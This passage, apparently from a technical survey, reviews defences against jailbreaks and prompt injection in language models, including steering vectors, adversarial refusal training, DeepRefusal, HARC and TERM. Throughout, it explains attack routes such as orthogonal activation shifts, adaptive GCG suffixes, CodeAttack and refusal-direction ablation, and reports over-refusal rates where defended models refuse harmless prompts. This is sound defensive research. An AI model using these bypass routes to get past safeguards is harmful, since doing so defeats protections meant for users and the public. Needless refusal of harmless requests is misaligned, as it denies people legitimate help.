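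These probes can detect only linear signals, so the decision could exist earlier in a form they missed. The argument may already be fixed by the time the decision is linearly readable, and steering could then come too late. SecAlign, a defence that retrains the model, limited the same wording search to 1 success in 18. The attack is therefore preventable, though SecAlign's training data included the same families of wording.

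A refusal vector could have a similar problem if a model works through a harmful request in its reasoning before settling on an answer. CounterSteer doesn't show that this happens, because following an injected instruction and answering a harmful request may depend on different computations.

### The attack closest to an orthogonal bypass

CounterSteer's formula suggests that an attack could weaken the defence with a large shift orthogonal to $\hat{d}$, without reducing the component along $\hat{d}$. The shift would lengthen the activation, and because the defence restores the activation's original length, a longer activation rotates less at the same dose.

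Russinovich first tested how much dilution would weaken the defence. Lengthening an activation by 25% reduces the dose to 80% of its former size relative to the activation, and this let some attacks on tool arguments succeed again. He then searched for text that would have the same effect, but the best he found lengthened the relevant activations by only about 1%. Editing the activations directly would therefore have defeated the defence, but he found no prompt that could, though a better search might, as with the gradient attacks.

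He didn't test text optimized to have a small component along $\hat{d}$ while still making the model follow the injected instruction. Such text would test an orthogonal bypass more directly, because subtracting the vector would do little to remove whatever made the attack work. The equivalent experiment for refusal would give an attacker the exact steering vector and dose, and ask for a prompt that gets a harmful answer without lowering the refusal component. If such prompts succeeded where ordinary jailbreaks failed, and reversing their orthogonal shift restored refusal, that would be strong evidence of a bypass.

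## Can a defence cover more than one direction?

Some defences can respond to changes in many directions, and they stop many jailbreaks that weren't in their training data. But requests disguised as code still get past some of them, several make models refuse many more harmless requests, and few have been tested against attackers who adapt to them.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

A steering vector makes the same edit to every activation, so it can't undo a shift orthogonal to it. Chen and colleagues replaced the vector with a small neural network that computes a separate correction for each activation. They trained the network on 500 ordinary harmless prompts, 500 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and about 1,000 plain harmful requests, but no jailbreaks.

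1. **Simulate jailbreaks.** Start with the activation $h_r$ of a harmful request that the model refuses, and add a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{\text{adv}} = h_r + Rv$$

The researchers use 512 such directions, found with the search described earlier. They set $R$ high enough that later layers no longer respond in proportion to the shift, but low enough that the model doesn't produce nonsense.

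2. **Train the correction.** The network gives every activation a score, $f(h)$. Training raises the score for refused requests and lowers it for harmless prompts and simulated jailbreaks. The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the defence follows it in 20 small steps of size $\eta$:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f(h^{(k)})$$

Training also pushes the gradient toward zero around harmless prompts, so that steering barely changes them, and makes it large around simulated jailbreaks.

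3. **Look for weak spots.** Adjust the 512 directions so that they lead to states where the gradient is small and the defence therefore corrects poorly. Then train the network on those states.

In the earlier toy model, a learned correction could reverse the orthogonal attack by raising $y$ directly.

The correction is still limited in size because training penalizes gradients longer than 1. With the Mistral 7B setting of 20 steps of size 0.2, it can move an activation by only about 4. The published settings also list only one token position for steering in each model, so the defence may do little against an attack that takes effect at other positions, such as in the answer.

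### Do the simulated states resemble real attacks?

To check, Chen and colleagues took activations from each family of real attacks and found the ten main axes along which they vary. The coverage of a simulated state $h$ is the share of its squared length that lies in the space spanned by those axes:

$$\text{coverage}(h) = \frac{\lVert P_a h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

Here $P_a$ projects an activation onto the ten axes for attack family $a$. The reported figure is the average for the 20 simulated states with the highest coverage. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have about 0.2% coverage.

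In Llama-3 8B, coverage of all six attack families rose during training, while the average harmfulness of the model's answers fell. Two variants of the training did worse on both measures. One simulated only states that made the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement, and the other skipped the search for weak spots.

Chen and colleagues offer coverage as a proxy rather than causal proof. High coverage can also leave large gaps. If all 20 of the best states lay along one of the ten axes, coverage would be 100% even though no simulated state had reached the other nine. The formula also squares each component, so a state on the opposite side of an axis from the real attacks counts fully.

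The measure also needs examples of real attacks, so a defender can't use it to check whether the simulated states cover a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet.

### Results and their cost

The table shows average StrongREJECT harmfulness scores across six attack families, the refusal rate on harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the share of school maths problems solved. All figures are percentages.

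| Model | Harmfulness: no defence | Harmfulness: defended | Over-refusal: no defence | Over-refusal: defended | Maths: no defence | Maths: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 16.6 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 20.7 | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 89.9 | 85.9 |

On Mistral, AlphaSteer did badly on attack families missing from its training data. When trained on all six families, it averaged 5.9. The new defence averaged 5.3 without training on any of them, so simulated jailbreaks seem to be a good substitute for real ones, at least for these six families.

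The defended Mistral refused about a fifth of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 12 times as many as before. The other defences in the comparison had even higher over-refusal rates on Mistral, from 26% to 83%. Taking more correction steps reduced harmfulness further but increased over-refusal, much as increasing the strength of a fixed vector does.

The network's ability to steer in any direction may matter less than its training data. Chen and colleagues compared their network on Mistral with a one-step linear correction like AlphaSteer's. Across five attacks, the average harmfulness score was 5.9 for the linear correction and 4.9 for the network. If the linear correction was also trained on the simulated states and steered along one refusal vector, as AlphaSteer does, then steering in a single direction at a well-chosen strength works almost as well as steering in any direction.

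### An attacker who adapts to the defence

Chen and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on Mistral with GCG, which searches for a gibberish suffix. Ordinary GCG suffixes scored 63.3% for harmfulness without the defence and 7.1% with it. Optimizing the suffixes against the defended model raised the score to 12.6%. When the attacker could also use the correction network to look for activations that it corrects weakly, the score rose to 15.5%.

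The defence therefore still stopped most of the harm, but a better search could probably cause more. The second search ended with a lower published loss, which measures how far a search was from its goal, than the first (0.82 compared with 0.96), even though it had an extra quantity to minimize. The first search must therefore have missed better suffixes, and the second may have too. The test also covered only one kind of attack on one model.

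### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Another approach is to retrain the model so that its refusals don't depend on a single direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) began by testing whether jailbreaks work by removing the refusal direction. They ran four kinds of attack on three models and found that, on average, successful attacks moved activations against the refusal direction much more than chance would predict.

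They then reran the successful attacks, but set each prompt's component along the refusal direction to the average for plain harmful requests. This effectively disabled all four kinds of attack. The reset leaves orthogonal shifts at the same layer in place, so those shifts alone weren't enough to make the attacks work. This is good evidence that these attacks depended on weakening the refusal component. A fixed steering vector might do less well, because it adds the same amount to every prompt, while the reset adds as much as each prompt needs. The reset would also give harmless prompts the refusal component of harmful ones.

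For each training batch, Yu and colleagues compute the refusal direction from fresh samples of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful requests, they replace the activations' component along that direction with its average for harmless prompts, and train the model to refuse anyway. This simulates the effect of a jailbreak without searching for one, so it takes much less compute than ordinary adversarial training. They report that it reduced the success of various attacks on all three models while preserving general capabilities.

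#### Ablating the direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a variant called DeepRefusal. They compute one refusal direction in advance and ablate it at random during training. They select each layer with a 50% chance, then each token within a selected layer with a 50% chance, which ablates the direction in about a quarter of layer and token combinations. They also train the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which prepares it for prefill attacks.

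A model could pass this training by moving its refusal signal to a new direction. A fair test therefore has to find the refusal direction again in the retrained model and ablate that one. Xie and colleagues ran this test, and the attack succeeded 0.2% of the time on Llama-3 8B, down from 92.5% before retraining. On Llama-2 7B, it still succeeded 36.9% of the time, down from 90.4%.

They also tried a version of DeepRefusal that recomputes the direction throughout training, as Yu and colleagues do. Ablating the new refusal direction in the resulting Llama-3 8B model succeeded 75.8% of the time. This suggests that the choice of direction during training matters a lot, although the test did not use Yu and colleagues' own model.

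The most relevant test for orthogonal attacks ablated two other kinds of refusal direction. In the original Llama-3 8B, attacks succeeded 90.6% of the time when they ablated a direction orthogonal to the usual one, and 46.8% of the time when they ablated a representationally independent one. Both rates fell to zero after DeepRefusal training, so training against the loss of one direction also protected the model against the loss of others. However, Xie and colleagues don't say whether they searched for these two directions again after retraining. Both attacks also edited activations directly instead of using prompts.

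DeepRefusal also had drawbacks. Llama-3 8B's score on a test of conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, and the retrained model refused 29% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The paper doesn't give the original model's refusal rate on these prompts, so the increase is unknown. Ablating the direction everywhere during training, instead of at random, raised the retrained model's rate to about 50%.

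### Linking the harmfulness and refusal signals

Chua and colleagues don't remove anything during training. Their method, HARC, trains the model to produce strong harmfulness and refusal signals together, so that an attack has to suppress both. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the activations' cosine similarities with the harmfulness and refusal directions, measured at the two prompt positions described earlier. On harmful prompts, training minimizes

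$$\max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Each term is positive when its signal falls below the target $m$. On harmless prompts, training instead penalizes any positive signal. The same rules apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, where the harm signal often returns after a jailbreak has suppressed it in the prompt. Other terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

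The training data contained only plain harmful requests and harmless conversations, so all four attacks in the test were new to the model. The average attack success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5 7B. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. CAST, the triggered steering vector, reduced the average attack success rate only to 35.5% in Llama and 58.9% in Qwen.

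### Requests disguised as code

Most of HARC's remaining failures came from CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as code. DeepRefusal also uses this attack to represent methods unlike those in training. The table shows CodeAttack's success rate in per cent.

| Defence and model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3 8B | 87.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-2 7B | 49.0 | 0.0 |
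| DeepRefusal, Gemma 7B | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepRefusal, Mistral 7B | 86.5 | 73.5 |
| HARC, Llama-3.1 8B | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| HARC, Qwen2.5 7B | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| HARC, Llama-3.1 70B | 68.8 | 24.2 |

The two papers used different requests and judges, so the table doesn't show which defence is better. But it does show that a defence can stop an unfamiliar attack almost completely in one model and hardly at all in another.

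Chua and colleagues say HARC is weak against CodeAttack because the attack's activations are nearly orthogonal to both the harmfulness and refusal directions, which leaves the training almost nothing to amplify. A simpler explanation is that the training data didn't include CodeAttack, and what the model learned from plain requests didn't transfer. In either case, the model seems to treat the disguised request much like a harmless one, so the failure isn't clear evidence of a separate refusal direction.

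Adding a standard preference-training method, which teaches a model to favour safe answers over harmful ones, reduced CodeAttack's success on Llama-3.1 8B to 6.0%. But over-refusal on XSTest rose to 10.0%, and the same addition made Qwen more vulnerable to the other three attacks.

Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC against an attacker who knew about it, and the DeepRefusal paper doesn't describe a prompt attack designed to get past its defence. Anyone who can retrain the model on harmful examples can also easily undo HARC.

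### A defence with no target direction

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, don't choose a direction at all. Their defence adjusts how much one layer adds to the residual stream while the model writes its answer:

$$h'_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}})$$

An $\omega$ of 1 leaves the layer's contribution unchanged, 0 removes it, and -1 reverses it. For example, an $\omega$ of -0.5 changes a contribution of (1, -2) to (-0.5, 1). The defence can therefore oppose a change in any direction if this layer makes the change, but it doesn't remove what earlier layers have added.

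TERM sets $\omega$ by measuring attention entropy, or how widely the layer spreads its attention over earlier text. It lowers $\omega$ if attention stays more spread out during the answer than at the end of the prompt. The table gives the average percentage of jailbreaks blocked across seven families, and the average over-refusal percentage on two sets of harmless prompts.

| Model | Jailbreaks blocked: no defence | Jailbreaks blocked: TERM | Over-refusal: no defence | Over-refusal: TERM |
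|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 38 | 97 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 98 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 30 | 89 | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43 | 63 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 45 | 87 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67 | 68 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 73 | 79 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

TERM did very well on the first three models, which are the main test. It blocked 97% to 100% of encoded requests, while the same models without a defence blocked none. AdaSteer, the best competing defence, blocked 75% to 88%. TERM's weakest results on the three models were on Gemma, where it blocked 83% of persona prompts and 84% of automatically rewritten prompts.

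The gains are much less consistent on newer models. TERM barely helped Qwen3 8B, which blocked 14% of requests hidden inside nested scenarios, up from 10%. TERM also made Qwen3 14B slightly more vulnerable to three of the seven attack families.

It's also unclear why the method works. When Dang and colleagues kept $\omega$ from going below zero, the share of jailbreaks blocked in Llama-3.1 8B fell from 97% to 42%, close to the undefended rate. The protection therefore comes from reversing a layer's contribution, but reversing an arbitrary contribution isn't guaranteed to lead to refusal. In a later check, TERM moved activations for suffix attacks toward the refusal direction and those for harmless XSTest prompts away from it, so even a defence with no target direction may work partly through the refusal direction.

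Like a triggered steering vector, TERM depends on a signal that an attacker might learn to avoid. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, and attacks spread over several messages, to future work.

### Why wider coverage can't rule out a bypass

These defences partly answer the coverage argument. A developer doesn't need an example of every jailbreak, because training on simulated states, or training without the usual refusal direction, also protects against attacks the developer never collected. In the only adaptive prompt test, an attacker with full access did about a quarter as much harm against the defended model as an ordinary attack did against the undefended one.

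No finite set of simulated states can show that every harmful route is covered. At any one time, 512 directions span at most 512 of the 4,096 dimensions in Mistral's activations, leaving at least 3,584 dimensions orthogonal to all of them. Most of that space probably has nothing to do with refusal, and the directions change during training, so the total coverage is wider than this. The defence also has to work on combinations, because a model's response to two shifts together can't always be predicted from its response to each one alone. Ten directions that are each present or absent allow 1,024 combinations, before counting different strengths.

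Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated states may not cover every way the defence can fail. They expect ciphers and other encoded requests to be especially hard to simulate by adding a direction to an activation. Their six test families included no attacks of this kind.

### Checking the answer as well

A separate check on the model's output doesn't depend on which direction an attack used. It reads the finished answer, or the answer so far, and blocks it if it looks harmful. If an attack gets past the internal defence with probability $s$, and the check misses a share $m$ of the harmful answers that result, the overall attack success rate is

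$$s \times m$$

For example, if 15% of attacks get past steering and the check misses 10% of those, 1.5% of all attacks succeed. But the miss rate $m$ has to be measured on attacks that have already got past steering, and these may also be harder for the check to catch. If they disguise the answer as well as the request, the check might miss 60% of them, and 9% of all attacks would succeed.

Errors on harmless prompts add up too. If steering refuses 5% of them and the check blocks 2% of the remaining answers, users lose answers to 6.9% of harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues note that filters on inputs and outputs can work alongside retraining but need extra components and computation.

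The answer may contain information that the prompt lacks, since the harmfulness signal often returns while the model writes. But the signal returned only moderately for CodeAttack, and Chua and colleagues found that even after HARC training, the model's activations for these answers still resembled those for harmless ones. A check that relied on the same activations could therefore miss the attacks that already defeated the defence. A separate system that reads the text wouldn't have that weakness, although it could also miss disguised answers.
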